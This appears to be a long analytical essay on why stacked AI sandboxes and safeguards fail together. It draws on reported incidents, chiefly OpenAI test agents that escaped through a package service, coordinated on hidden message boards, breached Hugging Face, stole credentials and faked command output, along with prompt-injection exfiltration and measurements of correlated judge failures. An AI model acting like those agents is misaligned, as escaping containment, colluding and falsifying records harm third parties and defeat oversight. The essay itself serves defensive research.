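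Repeated attempts can also cancel the benefit of an extra safeguard. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card reports that in coding tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning off, additional safeguards cut Shade's success rate per attempt from 45% to 9%. But within 200 attempts, Shade broke every scenario with or without them. The safeguards helped more on Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning on, where they cut the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts from 60% to 25%.

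These tests favor the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The tests set d to zero in the formula, so failed attempts have no consequences. Attackers should do worse against an operator with a working alarm.

### Defences that only cost time

Some defences can't stop an attacker and only make each try slower or more tedious. This friction can be very effective against people, because they get bored, their time is expensive, and they can usually find an easier target.

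Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that traditional security relied on this, because attackers couldn't afford to work through several layers for every target. An AI agent can probe thousands of systems at almost no additional cost, so a low success rate is enough to make a profit. If each of 1,000 targets has the three layers from the example and d is 5%, the attacker can expect to breach about five of them. That may be enough for a criminal who will accept any target, but it's less relevant to an agent inside one particular sandbox, whose chance of escape is still 0.5% per run.

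Models also seem to be getting more persistent. In one of Anthropic's tests, a version of the model with less safety training runs a simulated influence campaign on social media despite obstacles such as account suspensions. In one of the two scenarios, Opus 4.8 met 73% of the success criteria, compared with 57% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that the gains came mostly from handling the obstacles better, while the content the model wrote barely improved. During internal use, Opus 4.8 also sometimes kept sending requests to services that had rate-limited it, despite instructions not to retry.

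Agents don't get tired, but they can still stop trying. GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in most of its failed attempts at SandboxEscapeBench. Computing time also costs money, which can limit the number of attempts. An operator shouldn't rely on either limit, since a different model may be more persistent and the price of an attempt may fall.

A hard barrier, unlike friction, may have no way through it. Anthropic cites credentials that never enter the sandbox, which an agent inside cannot uncover however persistent it is. Most barriers are less certain. A hypervisor is a hard barrier only as long as it has no flaw the attacker can reach, and the Trail of Bits agent took about twelve hours to show that an ordinary virtual machine's hypervisor had several. Friction always yields eventually, so against an agent with unlimited tries it increases the effort required but leaves the chance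 of success at 100%.

Friction is much more useful when failed attempts can trigger an alarm that ends the run. Suppose the alarm has a 1% chance of ending the run in any hour of failed attempts, and each try takes an hour. Then d is 1%, and the attacker passes three layers about 13% of the time. If friction makes each try take five hours, d rises to nearly 5% and the attacker's chance falls to about 0.5%. Without the alarm, the same friction would only lengthen the average attack from 300 hours to 1,500, and 100 copies of the agent that shared their progress could finish in about a day.

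## Services allowed through every boundary: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and smaller cases

The calculations so far assume that an attacker has to get through the layers. But operators leave openings through all of them, because an agent has to install software, contact the company whose model drives it and hand over its work. If an attacker can misuse one of these openings, the number of layers hardly matters.

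Suppose three independent walls each fail one time in ten, so that all three fail together one time in a thousand. Code inside can also use k outside services, and the attacker has chances s₁ to sₖ of getting data out through them. If these chances are independent too, the chance L of a leak by any route is

L = 1 − (1 − p₁p₂p₃)(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

When all the chances are small, this is close to p₁p₂p₃ + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ, so each service raises L by about its own chance of being misused. With a single service that the attacker can misuse 5% of the time, L is 5.1%. A fourth wall lowers it to 5.0%, and further walls barely change it. With the original three walls, restricting the service so that s falls to 1% lowers L to 1.1%.

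### An approved address

Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allows connections to them. Anthropic describes an attack, reported by an outsider, that sent data out using only this permitted connection. The user had shared a folder with the agent, and one file in it contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

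"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic's engineers write, although they also call the filter the piece that failed. Both descriptions are fair, because the filter applied its rule correctly but the rule permitted too much. The engineers had thought of the approved list as a list of destinations, but they now treat each entry as permission to use every function at that address. In this case, those functions included uploading files to anyone's account.

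Anthropic's fix is a proxy that forwards requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the VM's session token. The proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of other customers. It blocks uploads to a stranger's account, but an agent that took over the guest's kernel could presumably disable it, since the check runs on the agent's side of the hypervisor.

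### Files that another program runs

A coding agent's job is to write files in a project folder, and programs outside the sandbox constantly read that folder. Some of the files are settings that determine what those programs run.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe, so it didn't have to break the sandbox itself. Another isolation layer around the agent wouldn't have helped, because it would also have had to let out the files the user wanted.

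One finding affected three of the products, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, even though different companies make them. Agents in all three could reach the same kind of privileged background program on the developer's computer, and that program could do what the sandbox forbade. Developing the sandboxes separately gave no protection because the vulnerable program ran outside all three.

The tools' developers fixed five of the seven flaws. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considers them hard to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them. The attacks require a developer to trust a project that contains hostile instructions, but developers open strangers' projects every day.

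Cohen and his colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors these hand-offs. They conclude that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". This goes too far, since by that standard hardly any useful coding agent has a sandbox. The risk depends on which outside programs act on the agent's files, and with what permissions.

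### A filter outside the virtual machine

The hosting company Vercel sells a sandbox that runs code in a Firecracker microVM and enforces network rules on the host, according to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*. As with Docker's proxy, taking over the microVM does not by itself give an attacker control of those rules. From August 18 to September 1, 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escaping the sandbox.

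Vercel knew that openings in a sandbox are dangerous. Its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* warns that code doesn't need to cross the VM boundary if the designers have overlooked even one network path.

About two months later, the security startup AIR published a flaw in Vercel's filter. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that code in the sandbox could use an approved server to relay data to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so the filter had no forbidden connection to block. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to fix it. AIR thinks the flaw is long-standing, in which case it was probably there throughout the bounty.

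The hypervisor and the host's filter run separately, and the chance of an attack beating both might well be close to the product of their failure rates. This attack did not target the hypervisor, so the microVM did not reduce the chance of data leaving by this route.

### The barriers around OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, AI agents used a permitted service to get out of OpenAI's test environment and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed chronology. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' conduct, mainly from July 7 to July 13. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are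 estimates.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 repaired flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a highly persistent research model that it did not intend to release. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quotes experts who blame this incident and Anthropic's on preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. The weaknesses differed, because the internet connection in Irregular's tests was open by mistake, whereas OpenAI had blocked direct access and kept a service that was supposed to be a safe substitute.

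That service was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. It supplied software packages so that the containers never had to contact public websites. The containers had to reach Artifactory, and Artifactory had to reach the outside world, so it spanned the boundary that the other barriers enforced.

| Barrier | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A container for each run | Keeping runs apart from one another and from the machine | Agents exchanged messages through the package service |
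| A VM beneath the container | Holding an agent that got out of its container | Two agents independently gained administrator access to it on July 9 |
| Outbound network controls | Blocking unapproved connections | They refused a connection on July 9, and the agent went round them |
| The package service | Supplying software without direct internet access | Agents reached the internet through flaws in it |
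| Monitoring | Revealing suspicious activity | Alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, of which only the last led to a lasting shutdown |

Like Anthropic in its hacking tests, OpenAI had deliberately switched off another barrier, the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking.

### Notes, an alert and a repair

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 8, an agent needed online files it could not reach to complete a spreadsheet. It tried and failed to get them through the package service, but left a file there in the process. On May 12, another agent needed a missing file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note in the service asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

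OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for the package service, so agents could leave notes in files that other runs could read, without exploiting any flaw. Over time, they came to use these files as a message board.

By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on what other agents had posted. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI observed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the training and testing continued.

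On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run turned the shared credential into administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The agents kept control of the service for another week, until their own traffic overloaded it late on July 4. During the recovery on July 5, responders found an administrator account the agents had created. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a fresh copy in the early hours of July 6. It also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the parts of the service the agents had exploited.

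The repair fully fixed the flaw, and METR reports that the switch to a fresh copy also erased all the messages. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that there had been a message board or why it mattered. Tests resumed on July 7, and new runs still shared a single package service.

### The second flaw

Just after midnight on July 8, agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. Later that day they set up new message boards. They no longer needed the old shared credential, because the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough for leaving messages.

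On July 9 an agent gained administrator access to the VM beneath its container, and that night a second agent did the same independently. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

Agents then searched Hugging Face for material about their tests. On July 10 one of them found 14 working user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Over the next three days the agents ran code in 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained high-level access to several clusters less than 13 hours after they were first able to run code in a worker.

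OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents mostly discussed tasks that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark's 898, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

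### How the agents went undetected

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

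The alert that finally exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and used a published kernel flaw to get from a container to the machine running it. By July 20 OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs. That day it also connected the two investigations when it found, among the agents' files, credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in.

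Different people at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem earlier. One team observed the message board in May. In June, on-call staff understood that a run was using it to move through the network. In July, responders found and repaired the flaw in the service. These three chances to catch the problem weren't independent, because each depended on someone recognising that a message board between test runs was dangerous. Real trouble may also have been hard to spot amid simulated hacking, as in Irregular's tests.

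OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but made in hindsight. Lack of warning was also not the main problem, because the June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach and reached people who diagnosed it correctly. Another alert would have helped only if they had also stopped the run.

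Some agents also tampered with the records a monitor might use. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents had faked the result of a command. All the cases it noticed were small tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

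The agents could use the most advanced version of this trick only after escaping their containers. Any monitor that relied on such transcripts would therefore share a cause of failure with the container.

### Runs that were supposed to be separate

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and meant to keep each one isolated. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

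The package service made this possible even without the shared credential. According to METR, its makers did not explicitly design it to keep different users' activity apart, and agents could notice one another's downloads before any of them had left a message. The containers separated the runs' files and processes, but every container could reach the same package service.

Sharing of this kind greatly raises the chance of a breach. Suppose 1,200 runs, one after another, each face three layers. Each try at a layer has a 1% chance of success, and a failed try ends the run. If the runs are isolated from one another, each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three layers, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.12%. If a run that gets through a layer can leave its method for later runs, the group needs only three successes in about 1,200 tries, and its chance is above 99.9%.

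The real runs overlapped, and nobody knows their odds of success, but agents did pass their progress from one run to another. About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that started it met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newer agent later directed hundreds of others.

The agents also treated individual runs as expendable. METR found cases in which an agent volunteered for an experiment that was likely to ruin its own task, so that the others could learn from it. Some agents recruited others, pressuring runs that had little budget left. An alarm that ends a run is a weak deterrent against such a group, because the group loses one member but keeps what that member has posted.

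Replacing the package service on July 6 erased the messages but not what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. In July, agents based on that model found a new way to leave messages within about a day of the tests resuming.

OpenAI later reviewed the model's reasoning during training and found that, in one training run, it had probed its surroundings more and more often. In some cases the training had rewarded it for doing so. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits the view that the model learned from the open channel to look for another one. It's hard to tell how much the channel contributed without a model trained the same way with the channel closed for comparison.

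Knowledge also passed between different models. On July 19, agents based on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator control without having to find a flaw themselves. The relevant attacker for estimating p₂, the chance that an outer layer fails, is therefore one that starts with everything earlier runs left behind.

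### Beaten all at once or one after another

OpenAI's report recommends overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks. It argues that with such controls, a group of agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". The chronology doesn't support this claim as a general rule.

Data can pass along a route only while every barrier on it is open. The July repair therefore worked for a time, because closing one flaw cut off agents that had already overcome every other barrier. But the agents didn't have to open all the barriers in a single attempt. They could open one, keep what they had gained and return to the next, so the attempts needed for each barrier add up instead of multiplying.

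The failed attempts in the two accounts show how little a refusal usually cost them:

| Date | Failed attempt | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tried to reach outside files through the package service | Other agents reached the internet through it by May 26 |
| July 6 | The rebuilt service rejected three requests for outside addresses | Agents got through about 35 hours later |
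| July 9 | Outbound controls blocked an agent that had administrator access to its VM | The same agent got out through the package service |
| July 9 | Agents tried to regain administrator powers over the package service | They obtained them on July 13 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face's access rules limited what one agent could do with a worker's credentials | Agents with other credentials got much further |
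| July 19 | Agents failed to attach a copied disk in OpenAI's cloud | A second attempt worked shortly afterwards |

These refusals are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI mentions various other unsuccessful attempts without counting them. A chronology of a break-in is also more likely to include obstacles that the attackers later overcame than ones that stopped them.

The agents also bypassed some barriers. They reached the internet on July 8, a day before the first recorded takeover of a VM. Their route did not go through the VM, so a stronger VM would not have kept them off the internet that day.

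The blocked connection on July 9 is nevertheless good evidence for independent controls. Administrator access to the VM did not give the agent control of the outbound filter, so the VM's failure did not cause the filter to fail. If the VM and the filter had been the only barriers between the agent and the internet, the agent would have had to find a separate flaw in the filter. The package service made that unnecessary, and OpenAI has since removed it from the environment.

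A few defenses did hold. Agents replaced a trusted test image in the package service with their own, which could have let them run code inside another container, but OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded it. That may have been luck, since the swap succeeded. The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody merged it. They took over a customer's container at the cloud company Modal and used it as a relay, but Modal says that its platform and isolation were not compromised. This is limited evidence that the isolation would withstand an attack, because the container already gave the agents the internet access they wanted and they had little reason to attack the platform.

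OpenAI's description would be closer to the truth if agents lost their earlier gains whenever an attempt was blocked. The agent that the outbound controls blocked on July 9 had already taken over its VM. The block did not end its run, so it kept that access and tried the package service next. If the block had stopped every run connected to the package service and wiped whatever those runs had stored there, the next agent would have had to take over a VM again without their notes, though it would still have had whatever the model learned in training.

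## Measured correlation between stacked checks on AI systems

The best measurements of layers failing together come from software checks around AI models, such as filters that screen an agent's actions before they run. These checks are not containers or virtual machines, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often a hypervisor fails. They are useful for studying correlation because researchers can run every check on the same inputs and count how often all of them fail at once. Nobody seems to have published such a count for nested isolation layers.

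Without a measured correlation, the estimated chance that an attack gets past every layer depends almost entirely on what the designer assumes. In *CivicShield*, a design for protecting government chatbots, Patil (2026) estimates that one kind of attack gets past four of the layers with probabilities of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. Multiplying these, which assumes the layers fail independently, gives 0.045%. With an assumed correlation of 0.7, Patil arrives at 8.2%. That is too high even on Patil's own figures, since the strongest layer alone lets only 5% through. But the range from 0.045% to 5% still covers a factor of more than 100, and Patil acknowledges that the correlation is an estimate that still needs to be measured.

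### Rules and judges

Yang tested five checks on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which the checks should block. One is a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that uses no AI. The other four are judges, AI models that read a proposed action and return a verdict. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted by multiplying | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
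| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the two checks' miss rates gives a good estimate of how often both miss an action in the first pair, a judge and a rule layer, but a poor estimate in the second pair, two judges. In the first pair, the rule layer missed 12% of the 59 actions that the judge missed, about the same as its overall miss rate. In the second pair, when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it 49% of the time.

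To compare stacks, Yang converts the joint miss rate P into an effective number of layers:

n = ln P / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If k layers fail independently, P equals g^k, so n equals k. For the rule layer and the judge, g is 0.119 and n is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer.

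The measure n can be misleadingly high when one layer is much stronger than the other. If one layer misses 1% of attacks, another misses 50%, and the weaker one misses everything the stronger one does, the weaker layer adds nothing, yet n is 1.74. Yang therefore publishes the lowest possible n beside each result. It is 1.06 for the rule layer and the judge and 1.00 for the two judges, so the difference in n between the pairs is real.

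A stack with a high n can still be weak. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have a perfect n of 2 but still let a quarter of the attacks through.

### More judges, much the same mistakes

The other pairs follow the same pattern. Any two of the four judges amount to between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rule layer and any one judge amount to between 1.80 and 2.13. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, it and any one of the other judges amounted to between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

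Larger panels give similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, 100 people had given answers, and the majority answer counted as correct. The models erred about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. By Yang's formula, the nine models amount to about 2.6 layers. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, since people often disagreed about the answers.

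Kohli uses a different effective number, which applies to votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average φ of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten other judges provide only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style and training seed don't by themselves explain the shared errors.

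The vote formula is wrong for nested layers, especially reliable ones. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 attempts and φ is 0.1, they fail together about 100 times as often as independent layers would. The vote formula counts them as 1.8 votes, close to the 2 that full independence would give, while Yang's formula counts them as 1.3 layers.

### What another layer adds

Yang also measured how many more harmful actions a stack catches when it gains another check. The four judges form four possible trios, which let through 98 harmful actions in total. Adding the rule layer to each trio caught 86 of these. Adding the remaining judge instead caught 22, although three of the four judges had lower miss rates than the rule layer.

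Improving one layer can also leave the stack no better. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack's results did not improve, because every trio of judges already caught all the actions that the new rules caught. The same could happen with isolation. If an operator hardens a container against attacks that the hypervisor would have stopped anyway, the container's p falls but the chance that both layers fail stays the same.

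These counts treat an escalation to a human as a miss, because the study had no human to receive it. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of them if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Yang reports that the choice of scoring rule reversed five conclusions. Operators face the same choice when they decide whether to count an alarm as a layer. OpenAI's alert on June 27 would count as a catch if escalations do, even though the test run continued.

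### How independent the rule layer really is

The rule layer's result is encouraging but rests on only seven joint misses, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang therefore says that the study detected no correlation, without claiming that it established independence.

The test set also favoured the rules. Yang's project built both the rule layer and the three collections of actions. It had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after failures on another, and the rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each. They missed 53% in the third collection, which covers areas the rules were not written for.

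Yang then tried 558 risky commands from another research team. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. When the rule layer was paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Much of the remaining overlap arose because some commands were hard for every check.

An attacker who knew the rules could word every action so that none of them matched, and the two layers together would then be no better than the judge alone. The independence was measured on a fixed set of actions, so it is much better evidence about mistakes by an ordinary agent than about an agent searching for a way past the checks.

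### Three ways to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested them against an automated attacker that knew each safeguard and adapted to it. The safeguards included text filters, probes that read the model's internal activity, and a separate guard model that classifies requests and replies. The attacker tried to obtain 100 harmful responses, and the researchers ran each attack three times.

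They found that "failing together" can mean three different things, each of which has an equivalent for isolation layers:

| Measured quantity | What it tests | Equivalent for a container inside a VM |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal | Can the attacker reach the same goal past each layer, with an input made for that layer? | Can one attacker escape from each, using different methods? |
| Same input | Does one input get past both layers? | Does one flaw or setting open both? |
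| Assembled stack | Can the attacker beat all the layers together? | Can code in the container reach the real machine? |

The overlap in goals, the overlap in inputs, and the result of attacking the assembled stack have to be measured separately. Suppose an attacker has beaten each of two filters on all 100 goals, but each filter catches every input that beat the other. The filters then overlap completely in goals and not at all in inputs. The assembled stack fails only if the attacker can find an input that gets past both.

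#### The same goal

Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how much correlation the attack produced without safeguards. They ran it repeatedly against the bare model and recorded which goals it reached each time. The average φ between pairs of runs was 0.62, because mostly the same goals were easy every time.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that leave out the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The researchers couldn't distinguish any of these pairs from two attacks on a model with no safeguards. The highest value was only 0.026 above the average for the bare model, whose three estimates differed by 0.094. Without that comparison, the values would suggest that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

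Adjusting for how often the attack reached each goal on the bare model reduced the average φ among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so differences in goal difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty.

The percentage varies across models and methods. On Llama-2, a model that refuses harmful requests more readily, difficulty accounted for only 34%. Yang's figure for pairs of judges ranges from 32% to 62%, depending on which other checks are used to score difficulty and how escalations are counted. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer. On the main set of questions, this measure explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, perhaps because people and AI models find different questions hard.

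Correlation that comes from differences in goal difficulty is just as harmful to an operator as correlation from a shared flaw, because in both cases multiplying the failure rates underestimates how often the safeguards fail together. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, since replacing one safeguard with another won't help much if an attacker can still easily achieve the same goals against both.

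#### The same input

The researchers next gave every safeguard the same 800 inputs from the attacks. Two safeguards blocked and changed nothing, so their φ with each other was exactly 1, the same value they would have if they were active and shared every weakness. Four of the seven safeguards returned the bare model's response to at least 770 of the 800 inputs.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison. The equivalent check for isolation is to test the whole stack with and without particular protections. On Daytona, this would have shown that four protections made no difference to the results, because privileged mode switches them off.

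#### The assembled stack

The guard model did nearly all the work. Alone, it let 3% of attacks through, and the full stack of seven let through 2.3%, too small a difference to show that the other six helped. The researchers therefore also tested those six without it:

| Six safeguards, no guard model | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, predicted by multiplying their separate rates | 14% |
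| All six, predicted from goals reached past every one separately | 47% |
| All six, measured | 57% |

(The 14% is calculated from the published rates.)

Multiplying the safeguards' rates is especially inaccurate here because the attack fails 26% of the time even with no safeguards. Each safeguard's rate includes those failures, so multiplying six rates counts them six times. The same error can occur with escape tests. If a model often gives up, an operator who multiplies its escape rates for two layers credits both layers for the attempts the model abandoned.

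The 47% figure does not depend on independence, and it was still too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a gap in the same direction for all four pairs of safeguards they assembled, and no pair outperformed its stronger safeguard alone.

The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused when tested separately. Isolation layers can interfere with one another too, as companies found when Cowork's VM blocked their intrusion detection software.

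A different attacker changed the ranking of the layers. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts and did worse against the other six safeguards, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the earlier attacker. The guard model was still useful, but an operator relying on the 3% figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of six.

### What carries over to isolation layers

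The methods for measuring correlation between AI checks transfer to isolation layers better than the measured values do. Whether a layer is a text filter or a hypervisor, an operator can't tell how much it adds to the stack from its own failure rate. That requires testing the whole stack against a specified attacker, with and without the layer.

Yang's contrast between rules and judges also gives some support to combining different kinds of isolation. But Yang compared two kinds of check, and Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't show that their more varied safeguards failed on different goals. All their safeguards protected the same model, much as several isolation layers may depend on the same host kernel.

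Some differences suggest that isolation layers fail more independently than these checks. A judge has to decide what an action means, and an ambiguous action can fool several judges at once. A hypervisor fails if it has a flaw or a bad setting that the attacker can use, regardless of how the agent's intentions might be interpreted. There is no obvious reason for such a weakness to coincide with a flaw in a separately written container runtime.

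Other differences make nested layers look worse than stacked checks. A harmful action has to get past every check in the same form, and wording that fools one may alert another. An agent in nested layers can use one method on the container and a different one on the VM, and can often keep what it gained from the first. It isn't clear which set of differences matters more, so there is no sound way to convert a φ of 0.43 between two judges into a φ for a container and a VM.

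Strong layers are also harder to measure, because φ is undefined if a layer never fails in testing and very unstable if it rarely does. On Llama-2, the full stack of seven safeguards blocked all 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly report this as no success within the attacker's budget, since 300 attempts without a success are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

### The missing experiment

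Existing isolation research has not measured how often layers fail together. None of the 11 papers on isolation or access control that Rashidi reviewed compared the two on a shared benchmark, so nobody knows whether combining them gives stronger protection than either alone. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran no attacks, and SandboxEscapeBench tests only the container, not the VM around it.

The missing experiment would set the same attacker against each layer alone and then against both:

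| Test | Where the attacker starts | What it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | On the host | A file on the host |
| Container alone | In the container | A file in the VM |
| VM alone | In control of the VM | A file on the host |
| VM alone, with findings | In control of the VM, with everything it could have learned in the container | A file on the host |
| Both layers | In the container | A file on the host |

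The test without isolation would show how often the model refuses or gives up when nothing blocks it. If the attacker does better against the VM when it has the findings from the container, knowledge from one layer helps at the next. If it beats both layers more often than the product of its success rates against the container alone and the VM with those findings, the layers probably share a cause of failure. Researchers would have to make these comparisons separately for each attacker, since pooling results from strong and weak models creates correlation by itself.

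Planted flaws can show whether a model able to exploit a flaw in the container can also exploit one in the VM. But the researchers decide how often both layers have a flaw, so they would partly be setting the joint failure rate themselves. To measure the real rate, they would need copies of many systems as operators run them, with late patches and careless settings. Repeated runs on one system would add little, because a software flaw that works once will often work every time.

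The experiment would also need to record crashes separately. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape, which makes sense for one layer. In a nested test, a crash in the container ends the attempt before the attacker reaches the VM, so the measured joint escape rate may be too low.

Testing whether weak layers fail independently takes a manageable number of systems. If each layer fails on 10% of 200 systems, researchers would expect about 2 joint escapes if the failures are independent and 11 if φ is 0.5. If each layer fails on only 1% of systems, they would need about 10,000 systems to expect 1 joint escape under independence and 11 if φ is 0.1. Researchers could therefore run the experiment soon on carelessly configured stacks, but probably not on well-maintained ones, whose owners have the most reason to multiply the layers' failure rates.

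## Designs that make layers less likely to fail together

Until someone runs that experiment, designers can't choose a stack by how strongly its layers' failures correlate. They can still look for and remove causes that have already defeated several layers at once. Each removal has a downside, usually less speed, less convenience or less knowledge of what the agent is doing.

### What OpenAI changed

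On July 20, 2026, the day OpenAI linked its own investigation to the break-in at Hugging Face, it began rebuilding its research environment. It required every workload there to run in a microVM, at first denied them all outbound network access, and blocked the package service before removing it altogether. The longer-term plan, parts of which were unfinished when the company published it, addresses several shared causes:

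| Change | Shared cause it addresses |
|---|---|
| Risky code runs only in sandboxes based on virtual machines | Containers use the kernel of the machine beneath them |
| One set of network limits at the sandbox and another at the cluster | A single compromised component could open the whole network boundary |
| Workloads and services cannot change their own network limits | An agent that takes over a service inherits its connections |
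| High-risk workloads get no internet access, direct or indirect, beyond a cached service for specific jobs | An approved service can bypass every other barrier |

The plan addresses the routes the agents took, but that is weaker evidence that it works than a test against new attacks would be. The most obvious remaining gap is the cached internet service. OpenAI already ran one in May, and agents in an unrelated experiment set up their own relay on Hugging Face by using it and access tokens that other people had left exposed online.

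### Layers of different kinds

If two layers have separate code and separate maintainers, one bug is unlikely to let an attacker through both. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that three recent Linux flaws that directly affected containers mostly did not affect gVisor. Separate code does not stop an attacker skilled enough to find a different flaw in each layer.

Mixing layers can also break one of them. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes the platform METR uses to test AI models, which has a strict setting that uses either gVisor or a microVM. One of the microVMs lacks a Linux feature that web browsers use to build their own sandbox. Tests that need a browser must therefore either move to gVisor or keep the microVM as an outer layer and run without the browser's inner sandbox.

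Organisations that look independent may also be running the same software. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes free plugins for isolating models during tests. AISI uses them and has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt them. Sharing plugins saves each evaluator from building its own, but a flaw in one plugin could expose all four organisations at once.

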